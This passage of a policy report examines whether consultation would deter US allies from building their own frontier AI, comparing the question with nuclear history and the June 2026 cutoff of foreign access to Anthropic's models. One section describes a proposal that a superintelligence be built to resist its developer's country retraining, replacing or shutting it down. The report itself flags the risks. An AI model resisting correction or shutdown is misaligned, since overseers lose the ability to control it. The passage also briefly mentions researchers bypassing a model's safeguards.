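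But most of these people remained opposed to a bomb even if Washington refused outright to defend them. The sample was small and did not represent all European elites. Some respondents may also have exaggerated their interest in a bomb, since Washington is less likely to abandon an ally that might build one.

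## Consultative channels that exist or are proposed for frontier AI

American allies have several ways to learn about new AI models and their dangers, but none of the main channels in late 2026 gives them a formal right to be heard before the United States makes a decision. Britain comes closest, because its AI Security Institute often tests models before release. Some writers have proposed more ambitious arrangements, which would restrain allied programs mostly by controlling chips. Two of the three most detailed proposals would leave the main decisions to the United States, alone or with China.

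| Channel | Who takes part | What it covers | When | If nobody acts on the advice | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British pre-release testing | Britain and the developer | A model's dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | After training, before release | The developer can release the model anyway | Consultation in practice, without a right to it |
| Network of AI institutes | Britain, Japan, Kenya, the EU, the United States and others | Methods of testing | At any time | Members have no joint decision to make | Notification |
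| Five Eyes cyber exchanges | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Threats and defenses | After an agency spots a threat | Each country defends itself as it sees fit | Notification |
| US briefings | Agencies that Washington chooses | New AI findings | After the discovery | Washington does as it planned | Notification |
| Paris Call alerts | Governments and companies that signed | Serious incidents | After an incident or a warning sign | No penalty | Notification, if the alerts start |

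### Britain's early look at new models

Britain's institute was set up in November 2023 and has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It has sometimes had exceptional access. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and about 40 other organizations. The British institute also received the model and in April published an evaluation of the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

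Testing gives Britain a chance to influence a release. If its testers find that a model would help criminals break into hospitals, they can tell the developer, who may strengthen the safeguards before release. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. The testers also see a model only after the company has decided to train it and paid to do so.

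Two events in September 2026 showed how easily Britain could lose this access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 early that month without submitting it to the institute, which it had never done before. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The stated reason was that "they're American companies," according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), published on September 25.

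Just over two weeks later, the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarized in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

A company interrupted the testing first and the US government second, so an agreement with only one of them would not have protected Britain from the other. The reversal might show British influence if complaints from London caused it, but The Straits Times describes it as part of a softer American line on international AI safety. Either way, Britain was not entitled to the testing it lost and regained, and it could lose it again.

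### Shared methods and shared alerts

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up institutes like Britain's, and many of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Chatham House describes it as a loose information-sharing network "not designed for political action," and says the United States belongs to it "on paper." Members can compare how they test models, so that they can interpret each other's results. This may make an ally's advice better informed, but the network has no part in American decisions about training, release or export controls.

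The Five Eyes countries share some of their most sensitive intelligence, and cyber and intelligence agencies from several countries already publish joint guidance. The United States also briefs allied agencies on new AI findings. Companies sometimes give such briefings too. In May 2026, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. A good briefing lets an ally fix vulnerabilities in its networks before attackers find them. But whoever gives the briefing chooses what to reveal and when, and the ally, like de Gaulle in October 1962, hears about something that others have already decided or done.

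At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China said they would reopen a government dialogue on AI safety that had been paused since 2024. The dialogue may give China a more regular hearing in Washington than some allies get. In 1973, some NATO members complained that Moscow had a similar advantage over them.

The newest channel is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, 2026. Its first signatories were ten companies and six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft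 are on both lists. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

The declaration's signatories say they are committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems," but the detailed terms are much weaker. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help." Nobody has to report specific kinds of incidents by a set deadline. Developers also agree to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so Britain's testers still depend on goodwill as much as before. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

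Even with a working alert system, allies would learn about incidents and warning signs but not about developers' plans. A government might learn that a model had escaped its developer's control, but not that the developer was about to train a larger one. Unlike a dialogue with Washington, the Paris Call brings allied governments together with some of the companies that make those plans. But it doesn't bind the US government, which can cut off foreign access.

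None of this has persuaded the most ambitious allies not to build their own programs. Macron announced a European frontier lab 23 days after hosting the Paris meeting. South Korea joined the network of institutes early and plans to start its own frontier project in March 2027. These cases are a poor test of a consultative voice, because neither country had much of one, but they do suggest that information by itself is not enough to dissuade allies.

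### Three proposals

Three detailed proposals would go further. One is Haydn Belfield's US-led partnership, which tops the AI column in the ladder of participation short of full independence. O'Keefe (2024) makes another in *Chips for Peace*, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

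| Proposal | Who makes the main decisions | What other members can do | What they can do if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led partnership | The US government | Hear about decisions and give their views | Withdraw their money, chips or staff |
| Chips for Peace | Each government at home, under standards the members negotiate | Help write the standards and check one another's compliance | Leave, and risk losing access to chips and models |
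| Superintelligence treaty | The United States and China | Debate, if the two invite them | Leave, and lose the right to run large AI clusters |

### Belfield's partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield suggests that partner governments and companies pool their money to build computing clusters that might eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The clusters would be in the United States, under the protection of its national security agencies. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies paid different amounts and got access to technology, contracts and aircraft according to their tier.

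He considers three ways to give the members real votes: consensus, simple majority, or the International Monetary Fund's system, which gives each state a basic vote and further votes in proportion to its contribution. He rejects all three as unlikely because they could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted.

If votes are weighted by contribution, the United States gives up more control as its allies pay more, yet sharing the cost is one of its main reasons to include them. Suppose, for illustration, that a partnership gives each of its ten members one basic vote and divides another 90 votes according to who pays. If the United States pays 60 percent of the cost, it has 55 of the 100 votes and wins every time, so the allies are in effect only consulted. If it pays half, it has 46 votes, and the allies can defeat it by voting together.

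Belfield therefore expects the US government to make the decisions and its allies to be content with being notified or consulted. Drawing on Hirschman, he thinks allies would still have some influence because they would settle some conditions before joining, could object throughout, and could always leave. Every year or two, the partnership would decide whether to build a new cluster, which would give allies regular chances to withhold their money.

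The threat to leave might give the allies some influence, because they have things the project needs. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea and Japan have important parts of the supply chain. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of energy. Allies could pool these in a project without the United States. The European Commission was reportedly considering proposals at the time to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have been a start. But Belfield regards this as a distinctly second-best option, and doubts that East Asian allies would risk American military protection for it.

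His plan would reduce the number of separate programs in a later phase. If the partnership went well, chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, or even exclusively. Private and national projects could then join it, settle for smaller models or build on the partnership's models. He claims that the design could absorb allied programs because of its access to chips, but he doesn't argue that consultation alone would make a government give up its own program.

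This phase could also weaken the allies' voice. In the game that Clark and colleagues describe, the stronger side listens only when the weaker side has an alternative. An ally that has folded its lab into the partnership and can no longer buy the newest chips has given up much of its alternative, though the Dutch would still have ASML. A departing ally might keep a working model if an institution in each country held a copy of the weights, but it would leave without one if members could use the models only through a connection to a central cluster.

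Belfield also describes a way to give allies a true veto, though as part of a separate agreement on chips. Engineers could design the chips so that a training run starts only after every party approves it with its own cryptographic key, much as launching the Thor missiles required a British key. The hardware would take time to develop, and the United States would have to let an ally block its training runs, which is the kind of power he expects it to refuse to grant.

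Consultation might have some value even without a veto. To consult its partners, the project would have to produce evidence about a training run and discuss it with them, which would make it harder for one leader to make a reckless decision in secret. This is a good argument for including allies because it could improve American decisions, but it doesn't show that allies would be less interested in having their own programs.

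### Regulation in return for benefits

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that the United States and its democratic allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping countries outside the agreement from developing dangerous systems. Other countries could then join. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 speech "Atoms for Peace," which offered help with civilian nuclear energy alongside controls on weapons. The United States and its allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could cut off the supply of chips to a country that broke the rules.

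Members of O'Keefe's proposed group would have more of a say than in Belfield's partnership. They would negotiate safety standards together, put them into their own laws and inspect one another. O'Keefe also wants the group to coordinate export controls, perhaps starting as a modern version of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Members might eventually adopt procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states." This would give allies a voice in the decisions that can cut them off from American AI. O'Keefe does not specify these procedures, which could range from informal consultation to a veto.

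Under the proposal, an ally that joined could train its own frontier model if it followed the common standards. The non-proliferation commitment is aimed at countries outside the agreement. O'Keefe still worries about government programs, since states may be tempted to build AI systems under their own control and would probably find it harder to regulate themselves than to regulate private companies.

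Benefit-sharing might reduce allies' temptation to build their own programs. Members could receive cheaper access to frontier models, reserved computing capacity, help adapting models to local needs, or cash. But the countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and the help would go especially to poorer countries. Rich allies such as Japan and Germany, which are better able to build their own models, might end up paying for these benefits. Benefit-sharing therefore seems better suited to winning over countries that could not build a frontier model anyway.

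Sharing benefits could also help an ally build its own program. O'Keefe warns that a country might take chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. American officials feared the same about nuclear knowledge in the early Cold War. Keeping the model on the supplier's computers avoids this danger but leaves the ally more dependent.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft treaty is therefore the proposal most clearly meant to stop allied programs, along with everyone else's.

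The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Several models from 2025 already exceeded this limit. A South Korean model that SK Telecom trained for 73 days on at least 1,024 chips probably did too. If the chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40 percent of their top speed, the run took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the limit.

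Smaller runs, down to 10²² operations, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, even if a Dutch institute were training a modest language model. Governments would also have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to monitoring.

Scher and colleagues propose that an executive council run the treaty, at first with only the United States and China as members. They keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Both members would have to agree on any new policy, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. Other countries would have a consultative voice only when both members invited them to a session, where the members could give them sensitive information and let them join the debate.

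They argue that a halt by the United States and China alone would not last, because the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. To bring in other countries, they rely on the two countries' influence, benefits such as security and access to permitted AI infrastructure, and, if necessary, sanctions, with almost no role for consultation. The treaty would also deny AI chips to countries that stayed out, and members could disrupt a dangerous project.

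The United States and the Soviet Union settled the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in much the same way, but they kept their own arsenals. The proposed AI treaty would stop American and Chinese frontier training too. An ally might find it easier to give up its own program if its patron did the same.

The council could later add countries with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development." Allies that expected such a treaty would have a reason to acquire leverage first, perhaps by starting a frontier program. Patrons would face the problem Blankenship found in nuclear alliances, where the allies most able to go elsewhere got the most reassurance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government yet has the political will for their treaty.

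### Leicht's case for access

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence how the United States and China develop AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he criticizes safety advocates who hope to use these countries to influence Washington and Beijing. He can't see an American government letting another country dictate its AI policy, since control over the technology is strategically important and defying foreigners is popular at home.

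Leicht argues that the EU's AI Act is the best attempt so far and is not going well. European governments have repeatedly delayed its enforcement, and a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US government to pressure the EU. The United Nations cannot impose limits that a great power rejects. Foreign rules had more effect when AI was a technical matter that mid-level officials could handle quietly, but now presidents and voters care about it. Leicht also believes that such efforts do harm, because they create resentment in the United States and use up bargaining power that a country needs for itself.

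He would rather see middle powers bargain for access. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a trade in which a country builds data centers for American companies that are short of computing power. In return, the country gets guaranteed access to their best models, on terms at least as good as American customers get. Chatham House similarly recommends long-term agreements in which countries offer frontier companies some specialized capability.

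Leicht also advises against trying to match the frontier. In *Import Imperatives*, he recommends combining less advanced domestic models with several separate deals to import the best ones. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. If they are right, reliable access to frontier AI should do more than a consultative voice to dissuade allies from building their own programs, because it gives them the benefits they wanted from those programs.

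Leicht's objection applies most directly to attempts to constrain American developers, which go well beyond asking to be heard. NATO's planning group did not constrain the president, yet Denis Healey thought it made dependence tolerable. Quiet talks between technical experts are also closer to the conditions in which Leicht thinks foreign influence once worked. But if he is right that AI has become too political for that, consultation may work no better than regulation. The White House's intervention in British testing in September suggests that even technical cooperation now attracts political attention.

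### Making access hard to take away

The best reply to Leicht is that an ally's access is not secure unless the ally can influence at least the American decision to cut it off. A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI would not prevent the US government from using export controls, as it did in June 2026. Leicht does not rule out that middle powers could affect AI development later, once they have built up their own strength.

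A writer for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, tries to solve this problem with commitments that the United States could not easily break. The writer assumes that an American company will probably build superintelligence and that the United States could then dominate its allies. The writer doesn't recommend that middle powers develop frontier AI, because catching up would be very hard, but argues that they should use the leverage they have now, especially their part in the chip supply chain, to get lasting guarantees.

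Some of the measures are commercial. Middle powers could host data centers for American companies, use so many American models that cutting them off would be expensive, and buy large stakes in the companies in return for guaranteed access. Others are threats, such as the Forethought piece's proposal that allies prepare to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses them access. This is also a form of exit, but allies could do it without building their own programs, so a patron that worried only about allied laboratories would miss it.

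The most drastic measure would make the bargain physically enforceable. Allies would supply chips in return for access to frontier AI, and the United States would agree to "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centers if it cut off that access. Allies could then punish a cutoff but not veto it, since the United States could still go ahead and accept the consequences. The threat may not be very believable, because an ally that carried it out would be attacking the country that protects it. The United States would also have to leave its most valuable computers vulnerable to foreign governments.

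A Forethought writer proposes that developers build superintelligence to refuse to help the United States crush its allies, in case the allies lose their economic and military leverage. The promise would then no longer depend on who was president. On an optimistic view, Americans would give up little, because they could still become as rich as they liked and protect their own security.

The same essay explains why this might be unacceptable. To be fully binding, the arrangement would have to survive every American attempt to retrain the system, replace it or destroy the data centers where it ran. The United States would have to permanently hand some political and military power to an AI. Allies would also find it very difficult to check the promise. Inspecting the training run would not be enough, because they would need to know whether the AI could resist all the people and other AIs that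 might try to overrule it, which the essay compares to predicting "who would win this civil war."

A more modest version would leave a consultative body some role. A Forethought essay recommends that middle powers seek access to the model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, for powerful AI used in the US government. It also recommends that they argue for military AI to obey international law. Britain and West Germany did something comparable when they drafted NATO's 1969 guidelines. Allies could examine a specification and suggest changes before the government relied on the model, but they could not make Washington keep to the text. The essay advises them to start now, because their leverage will shrink as the American lead grows.

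## The June 2026 cutoff of foreign access to Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models, then lifted the ban 18 days later. No ally appears to have had a say beforehand, and the government refused to exempt even Britain, whose testers had examined both models before their release. By December, South Korea and a group of European countries had announced large frontier programs, but the cutoff is only one of several possible reasons for them.

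### Eighteen days in June

Allies were gaining access at the start of June. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in over 15 countries for Project Glasswing, through which selected partners had used Claude Mythos Preview since April to find security flaws in their software. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that the new members included organizations in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. New members first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so some may not have been using the model when the order came.

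On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested several older, weaker models and found that they could do the same, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But the researchers' findings alarmed the administration. An official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

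Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. From then on, the company needed a license to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the order did not affect its other models. If so, foreign partners who already had Mythos Preview could keep using it.

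| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more Glasswing partners |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreigners from both, and Anthropic shuts them down worldwide |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
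| By September 10 | The EU's cybersecurity agency has access to Mythos 5 |

The order was aimed at foreigners, but American customers also lost access for the first two weeks. On June 26, some American organizations, but no foreign ones, regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned for everyone at the same time, but Anthropic's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

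Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, according to SC Media UK. The administration could therefore restrict allied access to a new model by request, without an export order.

### Whether anyone warned the allies

There is no public sign that Washington consulted any ally before the order. Users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to the University of Surrey. Two days later, the European Commission was still working out the practical consequences. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners," according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*.

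During the dispute, a White House official said that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies," according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss 'Trusted Partners' Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The official did not claim that anyone had received advance notice. The US may have privately warned close intelligence partners, but even if Britain was warned, it spent the following weekend lobbying to reverse the decision.

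On June 16, members of the House of Lords questioned a British minister about the order (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister said the government was "in touch with" Washington and monitoring the situation, but did not say when the contact had begun. Asked whether the controls would end if Anthropic fixed the problem, the minister declined to discuss American export decisions.

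Haste may explain some of the silence. One member of the Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The promise of consultation in NATO's Athens guidelines likewise applied only if time permitted. But the administration had found time to ask Anthropic for a pause, so it could presumably have called London too, even if only hours before the letter went out.

Britain had a voice with Anthropic but not with the Commerce Department. Its AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, and the government used what it learned to advise British companies on their defenses. Another member of the Lords said the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but did not address that claim. Anthropic says no outside tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a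 wide range of dangerous abilities, but this does not rule out narrower jailbreaks.

The dispute was about how serious one jailbreak was, and few people outside Anthropic knew the safeguards as well as the British testers did. But the Commerce Department already had its own experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the department acted against its own testers' view, or without waiting for it, a British opinion would probably not have stopped it. A required consultation might at least have delayed the decision if nobody had asked the testers.

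### What became of the requests for exemption

Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 member, would be "completely illogical" (Awesome Capital, *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, 2026). Another source told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment (Koopman, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, 2026). Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than to exempt particular allies, and they lifted them for everyone two weeks later.

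G7 leaders were meeting in Évian, France, that week. Several governments raised the idea of giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models, mainly with Lutnick at the opening dinner. President Macron took up the idea in talks with other leaders and with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

The phrase appeared in Lutnick's second letter on June 26, which let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. The letter also let Anthropic's own foreign employees return to work on the model. But the partners who regained access that day were American organizations. The allies may have supplied the wording, or both sides may have borrowed a term already familiar from Trump's June 2 executive order.

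The EU also took its case to the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Before the order, Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two sides were negotiating how to keep it secure. The Next Web lists ENISA among the organizations that lost access. But the Commission said on July 1 that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access," according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). So ENISA seems to have lost only the prospect of access, and it did not get Mythos 5 until September.

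The American reasons for lifting the controls show little sign of an ally's influence. Lutnick's letter of June 30 relied on Anthropic's promises to the US government to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious use, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The Commerce Department had also reassessed the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Lutnick said his department had worked to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

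Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. It made no matching promises to allies. The dispute therefore strengthened Washington's voice in frontier AI decisions more than any ally's.

The allies may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met both Trump and Macron at the G7 summit, which France hosted, and Trump later said that he no longer considered the company a national security threat. But American companies were complaining too, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter against the controls, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The order had also cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers from the company's models, which gave Washington a reason to end it whatever the allies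 thought.

### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after the controls ended. Access to American models was an obvious subject for them because the alliance already had a group for consulting on nuclear weapons, and its other members had just learned that the United States could cut off tools they wanted for defending their networks.

The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reports that an official told Politico AI and cybersecurity would receive only brief mentions in the summit's closing statement. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's work on cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they disagree, and predicted that they would talk on the sidelines. The State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone because it was reorganizing. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend,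 partly to assure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

An established forum can make it easier to complain, as Sperling and Webber argued about NATO. But someone still has to put the complaint on the agenda, and a government that hopes to regain access to a model may prefer to ask quietly. In the 1960s Washington itself proposed consultation because it wanted to settle West Germany's demand for a nuclear role. No comparable American proposal was under discussion in Ankara.

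### Statements, plans and money

Within days, politicians from nearly every part of the French political spectrum complained. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate and former prime minister, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate, called the episode a wake-up call. All three had reason to sound alarmed because an election was due in 2027.

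Many of them wanted more support for Mistral, which was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Nolan was writing on June 16, so the talks had probably begun before the order.

British ministers also said that the episode mattered for defense. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the country's AI capability the "central question" for its national security. Yet when the Lords asked what the government would do, the minister who answered mostly described existing plans: a £500 million fund for British AI companies and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The fund was already operating in May, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026).

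Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that the institute lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars." The minister promised only to take the proposal back to the department, and said sovereignty was more about controlling parts of the supply chain that others could not do without. Winter-Levy and colleagues give middle powers similar advice. Such control would make Britain harder to ignore, but it would not give Britain a frontier model.

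Germany's best-known step toward independence, the merger of the German company Aleph Alpha with Canada's Cohere, came before the order. AI Frontiers described the merger as recent on June 19, and the companies could hardly have negotiated it in the week since the order. The alliance between Mistral and Helsing, a German defense company, dates from even earlier, in February 2025. The newer German idea came from Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

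Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about critical infrastructure that depends on a single provider. Legion, a start-up that makes AI for lawyers, went to court because the order had cut off its developers in Canada. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and to "build around what we can't." Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it stands to gain if governments do this.

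The EU published its Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days before the order. The package's goal is to triple European data center capacity in five to seven years, with projected investment of €422 billion over a decade, though the Commission has not settled where the money will come from. Regnier cited the cutoff as a further reason to strengthen European technology.

South Korea and Japan are harder to judge. The June expansion of Glasswing included organizations from both countries. South Korea's national model competition was a year old when the order came, and its larger frontier project followed more than three months later. Japan was in the same position as the rest of the G7. Reporting on the cutoff focused on Europe, so the thinner record for Japan and Canada does not mean their governments did less.

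| Program | Sum | When it began or was announced | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing–Mistral alliance | Private | February 2025 | Under way |
| South Korea's national model competition | About 120 billion won in computing time for its next stage | June 2025 | Models trained |
| Cohere–Aleph Alpha merger | Private | Before the cutoff | Merger announced |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | By May 2026 | Investing in companies |
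| EU sovereignty package | €422 billion, financing unsettled | June 3, 2026 | Proposed |
| South Korea's frontier project | 4.7 trillion won | Around October 1, 2026 | Due to start in March 2027 |
| European frontier lab | More than €1 billion | December 2, 2026 | Due to open in the second quarter of 2027 |

Only the last two programs in the table came after the cutoff, and neither had trained a model by December. They also have the most ambitious plans for models, as we would expect if the cutoff had frightened governments into building. But governments were already moving toward larger programs, and in February CNAS described countries hedging against American restrictions. A government announcing a frontier lab in late 2026 could also have been motivated by jobs, defense or the rapid progress of American models. Better evidence would be a budget paper or cabinet record showing that ministers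 had rejected the program before June and approved it afterwards because of the order.

### Whether closer allies reacted less

Britain had the closest relationship with the developers, and its government reacted with some restraint. It asked for access, defended its existing strategy and did not commit to a national model. France had a weaker testing relationship and soon took a leading part in a European frontier lab. By themselves, these two cases fit the idea that having a voice makes an ally less eager to build its own models.

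There are other explanations. France could build on an existing company, Mistral, whereas Britain had no developer of comparable standing. Britain also chose its strategy before June, and its government may have been cautious because it depended so much on Washington. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Their effort could reflect either satisfaction with how Washington treated Britain or fear of worse treatment.

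The testing relationship did help ministers at home. When the Lords asked about the order, the minister began by saying that Britain was "not a bystander" and that its institute was among the few organizations with early access. A consultative role with little influence might still dissuade a government from building its own program, because ministers can point to the role when critics demand one. That defense would be weak if access kept disappearing, and Britain's early access came into doubt again in September.

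The cutoff also did not drive allies out of American arrangements. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for chips and minerals, in late June, while they were still asking for Anthropic's models back. South Korea was already a member when it announced its frontier project a few months later. Allies were deepening their ties with the United States on supply chains while preparing to do without it in frontier AI. A measure that counted only whether they cooperated with Washington would miss those preparations.

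Beyond these comparisons, the episode provides little evidence about the effect of a voice, because no ally gained or lost one. Every ally lost access on the same day, so there is no group of consulted allies to compare with the others. In the decision rule used earlier in this report, the order raised an ally's estimate of its chance of losing access, while consultation mainly affects the other terms. Even if every program announced since June were a response to the cutoff, that would show that abandonment encourages building, but not whether a warning or a hearing would have discouraged it.

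The cutoff was also mild. AI Frontiers judged that Europe was not much worse off in the short run, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and was comparable to Fable 5 for most purposes. If allies had done nothing, it might have been because they lost so little. A longer cutoff covering every American developer would be a harder test, and its results would be more informative if Washington warned only some allies.

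Some observers thought even this brief episode would push allies away. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argued that the cutoff damaged the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized the volatility of American policy. A consultative body might reduce that volatility slightly by making officials explain decisions before they take them. But allies could not have planned around the American position in June even with perfect information, because Washington changed it twice in three weeks.

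### Access, a say or their own models

Most governments first wanted access. Britain asked for an exemption, the G7 discussed trusted partners, and the EU sought access to Mythos for ENISA. These requests would not have changed who made decisions about the models. The University of Surrey recommends securing such access through agreements between governments instead of commercial contracts.

Calls for national or European models came mostly from legislators and candidates, who were not responsible for funding them. Governments were slower, and the European lab appeared nearly six months after the order. AI Frontiers recommended building European models while also making American companies dependent on European data centers, talent and customers.

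Few countries asked for a formal say in decisions about controls. The United Arab Emirates made the clearest request. Its chip deal already tied it to American conditions, which may explain why it cared how Washington set them.

The EU came closest to asking for both access and a say. But Regnier said European law was "not up for negotiation" in the EU's planned technology dialogue with Washington. That limits what Brussels can offer in return for a say, since the administration's main complaint about Europe is its rules. In early July the two sides were still working out how often they would meet and how senior the participants would be.

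## How far the nuclear evidence carries over to AI

In the nuclear cases, a consultative voice played at most a small part in keeping allies from building their own weapons, and most differences between nuclear weapons and frontier AI make that part smaller. Allies use AI every day, American companies make many of the decisions about it, and few governments could afford a frontier program whether or not anyone consulted them. The condition that most favors a voice is that some allies supply things the American AI industry needs.

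| Condition | Nuclear weapons in the 1960s | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Power of a voice to restrain allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Protection held in reserve | Income and defense every day | Weaker |
| Who decides | The US president | Companies, and sometimes the government | Weaker |
| Feasibility | Several allies could build a bomb | Probably no ally can reach the frontier alone | Weaker, since most would hold back anyway |
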